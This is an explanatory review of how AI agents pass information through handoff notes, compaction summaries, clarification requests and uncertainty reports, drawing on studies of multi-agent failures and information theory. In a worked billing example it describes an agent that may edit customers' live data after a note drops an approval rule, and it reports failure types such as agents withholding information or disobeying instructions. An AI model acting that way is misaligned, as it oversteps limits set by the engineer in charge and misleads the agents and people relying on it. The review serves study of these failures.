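# Reliability of communication between AI agents: handoffs, summaries, clarification requests and uncertainty reports

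## What AI agents pass to one another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete a task in steps. It may search a company's files, run a program, read the output and decide what to run next. Agents often work in groups or one after another. For example, one agent may find the cause of a fault and another may write the repair. A single agent may also work for so long that it has to start again from its own notes. In both cases, agents pass on information mostly as short written text, and the next agent has to find anything the text leaves out again or work without it.

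All this writing is needed because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instructions, conversation and the output of every tool go into the window, so it fills as the agent works. A bigger window has limited benefit because of what Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls "context rot". *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), published by the company, reports that models recall the contents of the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. It attributes this partly to the architecture, which relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relations to track. Models have also seen fewer long texts than short ones in training. The decline is gradual and affects some models less than others, but the article reports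 it in all of them.

One way around the limit is to divide the work. An agent called an orchestrator splits a task into parts and gives each part to a subagent, which works in its own context window and reports back. According to Anthropic, a subagent may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If it read 40,000 tokens and returned 2,000, the orchestrator would receive a twentieth as much text. This keeps the orchestrator's own window clear, but it also creates a risk because the orchestrator doesn't see the full text.

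The channel from orchestrator to subagent is just as narrow. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that, in its toolkit for building on Claude, the orchestrator passes an ordinary subagent only a written prompt. The subagent also loads its own standing instructions, its tools and usually a file of notes on the project, but it gets none of the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. (Developers can instead choose a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far but starts with a context window as full as the original's.) *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), points out that subagents in such systems generally cannot see the full task. If the orchestrator leaves a rule out of the prompt, the subagent may have no way of knowing that the rule exists.

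### Compaction is a handoff too

In a handoff, one agent (the predecessor) passes a task or its results to another (the successor). The successor gets a short text, called a note, in place of the record, which is the full log of what the predecessor saw and did.

A single agent also relies on a summary when its history outgrows its context window. Software has the agent write the summary and then drops the history from the window, which engineers call compaction. Under the default settings in Anthropic's *Compaction* (2026), this happens once a conversation passes 150,000 tokens. The default instruction to the model includes a warning that the raw history "will be replaced with this summary" and a request for the state of the work, the next steps and anything learned. The testing software of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a similar default instruction, which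 covers the task overview, current state, important discoveries and next steps.

A model that resumes after compaction has only a summary of the dropped steps, as a new agent might after a handoff. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) treats compaction, subagent reports and takeovers of unfinished work as a single operation, and one of its experiments supports this. Models played eight rounds of small text games with hidden rules, scoring from 0 to 5 in each. In one condition, a single agent played all eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, a fresh agent played each round after reading the complete record of the earlier ones. For two of the three models tested, the difference between the conditions was too small to distinguish from zero. For the third, the fresh agents did slightly better, by about half a point. The games are small and the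 margins of error wide, at around half a point either way. Still, changing agents seems to do little harm until a short text replaces the full record.

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep the last few turns word for word and summarize only the older ones. OpenAI's compaction service produces an encrypted item that people are not supposed to read, so developers can't inspect what survived. One advantage of compaction over a handoff between different agents is that the writer and reader are normally the same model doing the same job, so they are likely to use words the same way.

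### Four kinds of message

Suppose a company's software sometimes charges customers twice for one invoice. An orchestrator assigns three agents: an investigator to find the cause, a coder to fix it and a reviewer to check the fix. After a few hundred steps, the investigator is about 70% sure that the software resends the charge under a new ID when the payment provider is slow to respond, and that the provider processes it as a second payment. The investigator has ruled out duplicate invoices and overlapping billing runs. The engineer in charge has told it to get approval before touching the production table, the live database table of customers' charges.

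The investigator "knows" all of this only in the sense that the information is in its context window or somewhere it can look it up, and none of it is in the coder's context window.

**The handoff message** gives the coder its task and what it needs to carry on. The investigator has the whole record and writes perhaps a paragraph. The coder cannot see the searches, the dead ends or the engineer's own words. If the message doesn't mention a possible cause, the coder cannot tell whether the investigator ruled it out or never considered it. The coder also cannot see what the investigator has already done in the outside world. *Do Not Restart* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt, and a successor that starts the job over would pay again.

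**A summary** is an account of the work so far. Its reader may be the orchestrator or the same agent after compaction, and a handoff message usually includes one. The writer knows the full course of events and keeps what looks important at the time, but the reader cannot go back for what was left out. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". For example, if two of the double charges happened without a slow response from the provider, an investigator who is fairly confident of the cause might omit them as noise, even though they would be the best lead if the repair failed.

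In **a clarification request**, the sender is the agent that lacks information. The coder knows what it is about to do and what its instructions leave out, but the agent that receives its question cannot see the work that prompted it. That agent could easily answer yes to "Should I fix the records too?" without realising that the records are in the production table. Agents can also fail to ask. Reid and colleagues give the example of the instruction "set the counter", which doesn't specify which counter or what value, and note that a language model may make up the missing details. The system's design can also discourage questions, because a subagent that can communicate only through its final message has to stop working to ask one.

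**An uncertainty report** is the part of a message that gives how likely a claim is to be right, and why. The investigator has the evidence for its 70%. It may write the number, or "probably", or nothing. A coder who gets the bare number cannot tell whether it rests on a pile of log entries or on a hunch, and has no idea whether this agent's 70% claims come true seven times in ten. (Calibration is the name for that match between stated confidence and results.)

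Evidence on what agents write to each other by default is thin. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) derived five categories from the contents of 41,330 discussions in which three agents worked on a problem in mathematics, question answering or code. The categories were an answer, the reasoning for it, a check of that reasoning, a reference to another agent's message, and a statement that the answer stays as it was. Neither questions nor levels of confidence had a category. Checks appeared in roughly 30% to 44% of messages in the system that had agents debate, but in under 10% in three of the other four systems. Both models came from the Qwen2.5 family, which is now well behind the frontier, and the agents had little to ask about because they were all discussing the same self-contained problem. A doubt expressed in the middle of an argument would probably have counted as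 reasoning, so the study shows only that doubt and questions were not prominent enough to need their own categories.

### A poor note and a good one

Here is a note that the investigator might plausibly send to the coder.

> The double charges come from the retry code in the payment module. Please fix it and clean up the affected records.

It reads well and points to the likeliest place. What it lost is easier to see beside what the investigator knew.

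| What the investigator knew | What the poor note has | What the coder may do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| It was about 70% sure of the cause | A flat statement of the cause | Write the repair without testing the cause first |
| Two of the eleven double charges do not fit | Nothing | Close the job with a second fault still there |
| It had ruled out duplicate invoices and overlapping runs | Nothing | Check both again if the repair fails |
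| No changes to the production table without approval | Nothing, plus a request to "clean up" records | Edit customers' live data |

The last loss is the worst, since the note omits the rule and then asks for the very thing that the rule forbids. A better version:

> The software sometimes charges a customer twice for one invoice. The most likely cause, at about 70%, is that the retry code sends the charge again under a new ID when the payment provider is slow to answer. In the log, 9 of the 11 double charges follow a slow answer. I cannot explain the other 2. I ruled out duplicate invoices, because each pair of charges has one invoice, and overlapping billing runs, because the scheduler shows one run a night. The engineer in charge does not allow changes to the production table without approval, and nobody has approved one. The next step is to force a slow answer on the test system and see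 whether the double charge appears. If it does not, the next step is to stop and report back before changing code.

This note is several times as long as the poor one but still tiny compared with the record. Its layout is close to that of a sample note in *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026), a paper on coding agents that take over interrupted work. The sample has lines for the problem, the work completed, the evidence, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next action. KC and Budathoki also keep a separate block for things like the changed files and the latest test result, so that the successor can distinguish what happened from what its predecessor believed. The sample, which they shortened for print, has no line for standing rules, but the billing case needs one.

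The rule also has to reach the reviewer. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes several ways a firm restriction can weaken as agents hand it on. For instance, a shorter summary may turn a stop into a caveat, or an approval from a similar earlier case may replace the one required now. The investigator's rule could reach the reviewer as "take care with the production table", which gives the reviewer no particular reason to ask whether anybody approved the change.

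Good wording cannot supply the approval either. If the investigator wrote that the engineer had now agreed, the coder would have only another agent's word for it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* covers this case for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run several sessions as a team. Software labels the message for the receiving agent as coming from another session, not from the user. In the mode where a classifier makes permission decisions, the classifier treats a relayed approval as untrusted input.

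### Delivery, form and fidelity

A message can succeed or fail separately on delivery, form and fidelity. It is delivered if the text arrives, and its form is correct if it has the right fields. Its fidelity is how far it preserves what the receiver needs to act correctly.

Software can check whether a message was delivered and whether its format is correct. In Anthropic's agent teams, each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on disk. Claude Code reports a message as sent only if it has managed to write to that file, and it discards entries that do not match the message format. The investigator's poor note would pass both checks. A stricter schema (a fixed list of fields that a message must fill) could force the investigator to enter a confidence level, but the investigator could still enter 100% when 70% would be accurate.

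Fidelity is harder to check because it depends on who reads the message. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that "Substation 7 is now stable". This is true in the engineering sense, and another engineer would understand that the substation is no longer about to set off a chain of failures but is fragile and cannot yet carry a full load. The agent that drafts public announcements takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power as normal. They do, and the substation fails again, worse than before.

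Even a complete note can be ineffective. Each game in the experiments above had a designer's note that stated the rules in at most 300 characters. Liu admitted a game only if a test model given the note reached the goal in at least eight out of ten rounds. Several notes that stated every rule failed this test until they were reworded.

Liu could also grade the agents' own notes fact by fact, since the rules of the 56 games amount to 323 facts. A second model reads only the note and answers a multiple-choice question on each fact, with "the note does not say" among the options, so each fact is graded as right, wrong or absent. Two such models agreed on 91% of the judgements they shared. This method finds what a note has lost, but a complete but badly worded note could still score well, and the only way to catch that is to watch the receiver act. In ordinary work, such as fixing a billing fault,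 nobody lists beforehand everything a coder will need to know, so most studies of handoffs measure fidelity indirectly, by whether the successor finishes the task and how much extra work it has to do.

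## How often communication causes failures, and how they are traced

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) give the broadest count of how teams of agents go wrong. They ran seven existing multi-agent systems on tasks such as writing software and solving mathematics problems, and kept the full records, called execution traces. Expert annotators read 150 traces without a fixed list of errors, described what went wrong, and merged the descriptions into 14 types. When annotators then labelled the same traces separately, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model, which agreed fairly well with the humans (kappa 0.77), labelled more than 1,600 traces.

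| Group | Share of labelled failures | Types in the group |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps 15.7%, not knowing when to stop 12.4%, disobeying the task's instructions 11.8%, losing conversation history 2.8%, disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning 13.2%, drifting off the task 7.4%, failing to ask for clarification 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, withholding information 0.85% |
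| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly 9.1%, checking too little or not at all 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% |

Failing to ask for clarification, losing history, ignoring input and withholding information are the failure types most plainly about communication. Together they make up about 12% of the labels, and failing to ask accounts for more than half of that share. These are percentages of labelled failures, so they don't show how likely a run is to fail for one of these reasons.

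The table follows the paper's third version. An earlier version put the three groups at 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes those numbers. *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks at each handoff, leaves out the frequencies of individual failure types because they differ between revisions.

The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on current models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the 14 types to agents running on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, but the shares it lists match the older study's exactly, so they are almost certainly not a new measurement. The mix of failures also depends on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in the original study shared an orchestrator and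 a workspace. Its own list of failures, for agents that each keep a private context, has no counterpart to lost history and describes the failure to ask for clarification as more acute.

The tiny figure for withheld information is probably too low, because a fact that an agent knew and never mentioned is much harder to spot in a log than a question it should have asked.

### Errors in runs that succeed

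An error labelled in a failed run may not have caused the failure, because successful runs can contain the same kinds of error. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, collected 3,211 failed debates, in which agents on open-weight models discussed a problem over several rounds. They also sampled 500 debates that ended with the right answer, and labelled the errors in these with a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates.

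Other errors were more common in the failed debates. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones, and a wrong framing persisted in 60% and 8%, respectively. This comparison is partly circular, though, because agents that reach the right answer have usually dropped any wrong framing by then.

A real correlation can also be due to a third factor. In the billing example, suppose the logs contain too little detail to reveal the fault. The investigator writes a vague note and the coder's repair fails, but it would have failed after a well-written note too. Or suppose the investigator misread the log before writing the note, which only repeats the mistake.

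A bad message does not always cause harm. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes receivers that adopt a sender's error, receivers that correct it, and receivers that replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Pitre and colleagues say that the sequences of errors they observed do not establish causality. They come closer to establishing it by running set-ups that differ in one respect on the same questions. Giving agents a tool for retrieving evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several documents. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference.

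### Finding the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a particular failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual test, Who&When, which is built from 184 failed runs of 127 systems. The systems were answering questions that require work such as searching the web and reading files. According to *StepFinder* (2026), 126 of the runs come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question, and these runs last at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose logs have up to 130 steps.

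Zhang and colleagues define the cause of a failed run as its earliest "decisive error". An agent's mistaken action is a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed, with everything before it unchanged and the later actions adjusted to be correct as well.

Three experts made the labels by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have done, without running these corrected versions. This took about 84 hours in total. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed them.

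Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to identify the agent and step responsible for each failure. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, averaged over both kinds of system and over trials with and without the correct answer to the question. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, it named the right agent less often but the exact step more often, in 14.2% of cases, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing. A third method, in which it repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake, mostly scored between the other two.

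Scores have risen a lot since then, and much of the gain comes from better models. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports scores of 55.2% for steps and 71.2% for agents on the algorithm-built teams, using Claude Opus 5. Plain step-by-step reading with the same model scores 42.4% for steps, compared with 15.3% for GPT-4o, or 25.5% when GPT-4o saw the correct answer. On Magentic-One's longer logs, the best step score in that comparison is 29.3%, shared by three methods, one of which also has the best agent score, 72.4%. Developers can therefore often learn which agent to look at, but they still have to search for the step.

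An approximate location may be good enough for that search. In *DeFA* (2026), which pools both kinds of run, the step-by-step baseline finds the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases and comes within three steps in about 60%. That margin is wide, since three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step log.

The labels are open to dispute. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites work arguing that failures often have no single step at fault. It also warns that the position of the labelled step distorts the scores, so it measures each method by its improvement over a guess based on position alone. One remedy is to plant errors deliberately, so that their location is known. *BLADE* (2026) tests on a mix of planted and natural failures, some from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 multi-agent runs from the same dataset. It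 skips the single-agent runs, on which methods already score near the maximum, so attribution is evidently harder when several agents are involved.

### Replaying a run with one message changed

A replay makes the correction that the Who&When annotators only imagined. Suppose the investigator wrote a poor note and the coder's repair then failed. A developer restores the run to the moment before the note arrived, adds the sentence "two of the eleven double charges do not fit" to the note, and lets the coder and the reviewer continue. The task is as hard as before and the investigator has made the same mistakes, so neither can explain a different outcome.

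One replay proves little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. In an invented example, the original note leads to a working repair in 6 of 20 replays, and the note with the missing sentence added does so in 15 of 20. Adding the sentence then raises the success rate by about 45 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Replays with an irrelevant sentence of the same length added instead would show whether any edit shifts the result.

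The later agents in a replay behave as they really would, whereas the definition in Who&When assumes that they get everything right. If the coder ignores the added sentence, the repair didn't fail because that sentence was missing. Replays can miss a cause when a note lacks two facts and the coder needs both, because restoring only one doesn't change the outcome. A replay also can't undo real actions such as payments, so the developer needs a test copy of anything the agents can change. Cemri and colleagues mention AGDebugger, a tool for editing message histories.

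Chun and Ahmed used a related method in 247,980 re-runs, with the five categories of content described earlier. They organised three agents in five ways: two chains, a debate with a judge, and two arrangements in which every agent revises its answer after seeing the others'. The problems came from six benchmarks, two each for mathematics (GSM8K, MATH500), general questions (MMLU, StrategyQA) and code (CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench). They masked one category at a time, such as all reasoning, before the other agents could read it. As a control, they masked random passages of the same average length. The experiment measures how much each category matters, but it cannot identify which message caused a particular run to fail.

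Across all the re-runs, masking reasoning turned success into failure in 5.7% of samples, and masking references to other agents' messages did so in 4.8%. Masking answers turned failure into success more often than the reverse, perhaps because agents copy answers they see. The control hardly changed accuracy. The same masking could raise or lower accuracy depending on how the agents were arranged. In mathematics with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, masking reasoning lowered accuracy by 18.6% in a chain of agents with assigned roles and raised it by 18.1% in a chain of uniform agents.

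Some of the largest effects are hard to believe. Chun and Ahmed report that, in one arrangement, masking references to other agents cut accuracy on general questions by 31%. But these references appeared in only 0.09% of the messages, and each discussion had at most nine messages, so fewer than one discussion in a hundred could have contained one. The pooled figures are more plausible, although they come from the same re-runs.

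Chun and Ahmed also tried to repair failures by requiring agents to include reasoning, a check and, where possible, a reference to an earlier message. Their headline recovery rate of 86% is the best result among runs that had succeeded before masking made them fail. Runs that had failed all along recovered 4% to 30% of the time on average, depending on the model and the kind of task.

### Splitting the facts among agents

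*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that agents in a debate all see the same question and evidence, so their discussion mainly revises answers. To test whether agents pass on what only they know, researchers have to control which facts each agent receives. Psychologists have done this with people since 1985, in "hidden profile" experiments. The facts that everyone holds favour a wrong choice, and the group can identify the right one only if members share what they alone know. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that these groups discuss shared facts far more than unshared ones, and choose correctly much less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

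*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns this design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The remaining two know the facts that rule out the tunnel. The right choice is North Hill, which also has a driveway.

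Across 15 models, groups of agents with the facts split among them were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had every fact. The best group, running on Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67%. To test whether the groups were failing to share facts or failing to reason from them, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and put everything each agent knew into its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the agents could usually reach the right answer once they had the facts.

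A milder intervention also helped. For two rounds, each agent had to give one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then sum up the evidence before voting. GPT-4.1 then reached 80%. Simply telling the agents to share everything got it to only 47% on three tasks. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the generated tasks were included only if a model failed most of them without discussion, so the 30% figure does not estimate how well teams do on ordinary work.

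*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) found another peculiarity of HiddenBench by giving a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, only some of the facts. The model chose correctly 91% of the time with only the private facts and 6% of the time with only the shared ones, which was far worse than with no facts at all. A note-taker could therefore do very well on HiddenBench by keeping whatever the fewest agents had said.

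Their own test, CrossProfile, removes that shortcut. Each of its 60 scenarios has five facts supporting the right option, three true but misleading "decoys" and four irrelevant facts. Each group of facts is either shared or private, which gives eight versions of each scenario and 480 tasks in total. On this test, keeping the rarest facts did no better than keeping random ones (64.0% against 64.5% for Qwen). Keeping the relevant facts helped on average, but when the decoys were shared and the supporting facts private, even a perfect relevance filter scored 23 to 31 points lower than keeping the rarest facts. For example, a supplier's clean safety record and the nine days it took to answer urgent repair calls are both relevant to a purchase, so notes that keep only the safety record are accurate but misleading.

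Each line of the notes began with tags identifying the agents who had stated it. Imel and colleagues also tried removing or shuffling these tags while keeping the facts, wording and order the same. In the version with shared decoys and private support, removing the tags raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%. Shuffling them at random raised the accuracy of two smaller models by about 13 points. The tags had therefore misled the models, which gave extra weight to anything that many agents appeared to have said.

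In free discussions of the HiddenBench tasks, most of the evidence never reached the notes. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full, although the count relied on text matching, which would have missed paraphrases. A model chose correctly 25.6% of the time after reading the complete discussion and 35.9% of the time after reading nothing. Asking agents to give their evidence before their recommendation raised accuracy by about 31 points for Llama-3.1-8B and made no detectable difference for Qwen.

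A team of agents can answer a question correctly even when its shared facts are wrong. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split medical and disaster reports among agents, gave one agent false evidence, and added false claims to the shared notes. Teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly but scored 43.1% when they had to reconstruct the true shared facts. On one of the medical sets, GPT-5 scored 86.2% on the questions and 33.2% on the reconstruction. Many questions didn't depend on the corrupted facts. When Wan and colleagues corrupted the shared facts directly, later accuracy fell, and it rose again as they repaired them. Of the broader treatment plans that models wrote from notes with leftover errors, 43% were inconsistent with plans written from the true facts. A coding agent can therefore finish its task with a faulty note and pass the error on to the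 reviewer.

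## What a message must contain for the receiver to decide correctly

A handoff note leaves out most of the record, and most of those omissions are harmless. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, can measure the harmful ones, but only after someone specifies which decision the note has to support.

### Measuring what a note loses

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit, and each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely outcomes, so a fault with eight equally likely causes has three bits. Entropy is lower when some outcomes are more likely than others. For example, an investigator who is 70% sure of a cause has about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether it is the right one.

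Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another, on average. Conditional mutual information is the further reduction for someone who already knows a third thing. If Y is what the receiver has to get right, H is the history and M is the message that replaces it, the loss is

I(Y; H | M)

The loss is the information about Y that the receiver would still gain from the history after reading the message. In the example of the fault with eight possible causes, the log narrows them to two, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The note mentions only the payment module, where four of the eight could arise, so its reader is left with two bits of uncertainty, and the loss is one bit. A message with no loss is "sufficient" for Y, however short it is.

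The same quantity has a meaning for predictions. Under log loss, a predictor pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A 50% forecast costs one bit either way. A 90% forecast costs 0.15 bits when it is right and 3.3 when it is wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. The lowest average log loss anyone can achieve equals the entropy that remains, which makes I(Y; H | M) the average extra penalty that an ideal reader pays for having the note instead of the history. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats.)

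A message can be sufficient for one decision and useless for another. A sentence that identifies the retry code as the cause of the fault may be all the coder needs to find the right lines, but it doesn't help the coder decide whether it is allowed to edit the production table.

Nobody can calculate this loss for an ordinary note, but a related quantity can be estimated. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) had small models summarize documents for a given question and larger models answer it from the summaries. They estimated how much information each summary carried about its document by comparing the summary's probability given that document with its probability given the other documents. Summaries from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model carried 5.5 times as much information per token as those from the 1.5-billion-parameter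 version, and information per token correlated well with later performance (R² = 0.71).

With 20 documents, however, the estimate cannot exceed about 4.3 bits, and a summary of a patient's history could reach that just by making clear which patient it was about. The estimate also counts all information about the document, whether or not it is relevant. A breakdown of the summarizers' errors gives more direct evidence. Of the faulty summaries, 36% contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer, and 30% lacked details that the answer needed. Longer summaries would not necessarily have fixed the wrong answers.

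### What summarizing cannot do

A message M made from the history H alone cannot contain more information about Y than H does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H). The textbook *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) summarizes it as "No amount of processing is a substitute for having sufficient, salient data."

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to the dispute over whether teams of agents beat single agents. They prove that the lowest achievable error rate with the whole history is no higher than with only a note written from it. A reader with the history could write the same note for itself and then do whatever the note's reader would have done, with the same error rate.

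Real models don't make the best possible use of a long text. Tran and Kiela represent this by giving the single agent a degraded copy of its history, in which relevant facts are harder to recover. The inequality still guarantees that the note contains no more information than the true history, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the degraded copy, so an agent that reads a good note can do better than the single agent.

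In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026), Xie, Zhou and colleagues found that a short message can help a receiver more than the sender's full context. They tested the small model Qwen3.5-9B on ContextBench, a test for coding agents, where it had to choose the right target, such as a file, and the right kind of action for the next step. It succeeded 63.3% of the time with only its own limited view and 29.4% with the sender's full context. A message of at most 128 tokens from a much larger Qwen model raised its success rate to 77.5%. When a second copy of the small model wrote the message, the rate was 56.5%, far better than with the full context but worse than with no message. Much of the benefit evidently came from the larger model's ability to pick out what mattered.

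*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information for observers with limited computing power, and by this definition computation can create information. The investigator's count, which shows that 9 of 11 double charges follow a slow answer, adds no information to the log in the classical sense, but it means the coder doesn't have to count them.

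The inequality also does not apply when new information is added. The investigator may run another test, whose result was not in the history. A model may also draw on its training, so that the note does not come from the history alone, though what the model adds may be wrong. The coder never had the investigator's history, so any true and relevant sentence helps the coder.

### Two honest reports that decide nothing

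In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen break successful communication into three requirements. The form of the message must be able to hold the information the decision needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick and send the relevant evidence (selection), and the receiver must use it correctly (utilization).

Their example for sufficiency involves a customer's order. One agent knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. Each agent therefore honestly reports a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order, whichever type it has seen. A receiver learns nothing from these two reports, but would know for certain whether the delivery matches if the agents sent the connector types instead.

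Chu and Shen call the difference the reporting loss:

Δ = R(P) − R(U) = I(Y; U | S, P)

Here U is the agents' private evidence, S is the evidence they share, and P is the list of probabilities they report. R(P) and R(U) are the lowest average log losses achievable from S together with P or U, respectively. The formula assumes the reported probabilities are exactly right, so Δ measures the information lost by sending probabilities instead of evidence, even when every agent is honest and calibrated. In the connector example, R(P) is one bit and R(U) is zero, so the reports lose the whole bit.

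Reported probabilities are sometimes enough for the receiver to decide correctly. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and a shared inspection that is right 75% of the time indicates a fault. Three agents each read a private instrument that is right 70% of the time, and all three readings also indicate a fault. Each agent should report 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. Averaging the reports gives 87.5% again, which is too low because it ignores that the readings support one another. Multiplying the odds gives 343 to 1, which is too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing that by the inspection's odds of 3 to 1 twice gives the correct answer, about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. This correction works because the instruments err independently given the machine's true state. In Chu and Shen's experiment, corrected pooling matched the exact answer on every pattern of readings,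 with an average log loss of 0.440 nats, compared with 0.514 for averaging and 0.560 for uncorrected multiplication.

A harder version of the order added capacity and temperature requirements and some irrelevant details. A formula that pooled the agents' probabilities with the same correction got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that received the specifications got all 60. The two Qwen3.5 models tested, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, had reported their probabilities exactly, so more honest reporting or better arithmetic would not have helped. About 72% of all possible combinations are incompatible under the task's rules, so always answering "incompatible" would have scored about as well as the formula.

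Chu and Shen used another task in which they could set the reporting loss in advance. Each of two agents saw a noisy sensor reading and half of a code that was meaningless without the other half. Across nine settings, the penalty for the 27-billion-parameter model's reports stayed within 0.020 nats of the formula's value. The smaller model deviated more because it made errors in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

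Agents who keep exchanging opinions can have a similar problem. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which two agents immediately agree on which action is best but still do badly. If a perfect exchange would take c bits, their utility is at most 2^(−c/2), on a scale where the highest reward is 1. When c is 20, this limit is about 0.001. Agreement between the investigator and the reviewer is therefore weak evidence that either has learned what the other knows.

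### Sending everything or asking first

To study selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a maintenance manual that maps each error code to a yes-or-no decision. A second agent knew which code had come up. If the first agent has to send its message without knowing the code, it needs roughly one bit per row to be sure of including the right decision, or about 64 bits for a 64-row manual. If the second agent sends the code first, the same manual takes six bits for the code and one for the reply.

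The agents could deliver at most 64 tokens. Under a fixed rule of sending as many rows as would fit, the sender sent seven, which included the requested row in 29 of 100 cases. The reader had to guess in the other 71 and got 74 of the 100 right overall. With the code sent first, both Qwen models got all 100 right. When everyone knew the code from the start, both methods got 100, so the gap came from the sender not knowing the question. Models that chose which rows to send did a little worse than the fixed rule, partly because they sent fewer rows than would fit.

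The advantage of asking first disappeared when Chu and Shen made the format more compact. Each row had taken about seven tokens because the message spelled out its number and value. They then packed four rows into each character, in an order that both sides knew, and the entire 64-row manual fit into about 30 tokens. With this format, the 27-billion-parameter model answered all 50 sampled cases correctly with either method. An orchestrator that can send a subagent everything relevant in a compact form gains little from a round of questions, at least when the material is this regular.

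Asking also takes more computation than the number of delivered tokens suggests. It took three model calls instead of one, and with the larger model, total processing rose from 4,700 to about 12,200 tokens per case. Asking can also fail. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and answered 35 cases correctly, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. When the smaller Qwen model left out the code, the reader usually made a confident guess, giving a probability of 0 or 1 in 17 of the 18 cases it got wrong.

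Agents also failed to select the right facts when they discussed the harder orders in turn. The two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right, and every wrong answer came after an agent left out a fact the decision needed. The protocol had recommended that the first speaker send at most two facts when three were relevant, so a badly divided word limit was enough to cause the omissions.

### Using what arrived

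A receiver can decide wrongly even from a complete message if it has too few tokens for reasoning. Chu and Shen enlarged the manual to 1,024 rows, which in compact form still fitted within a limit of 256 tokens. The reader had every row and the code. With 4,096 tokens for reasoning, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and with the same prompts and 32,768 tokens, it answered all 25. The difference is only three cases, but the reasoning limit was the only thing that changed.

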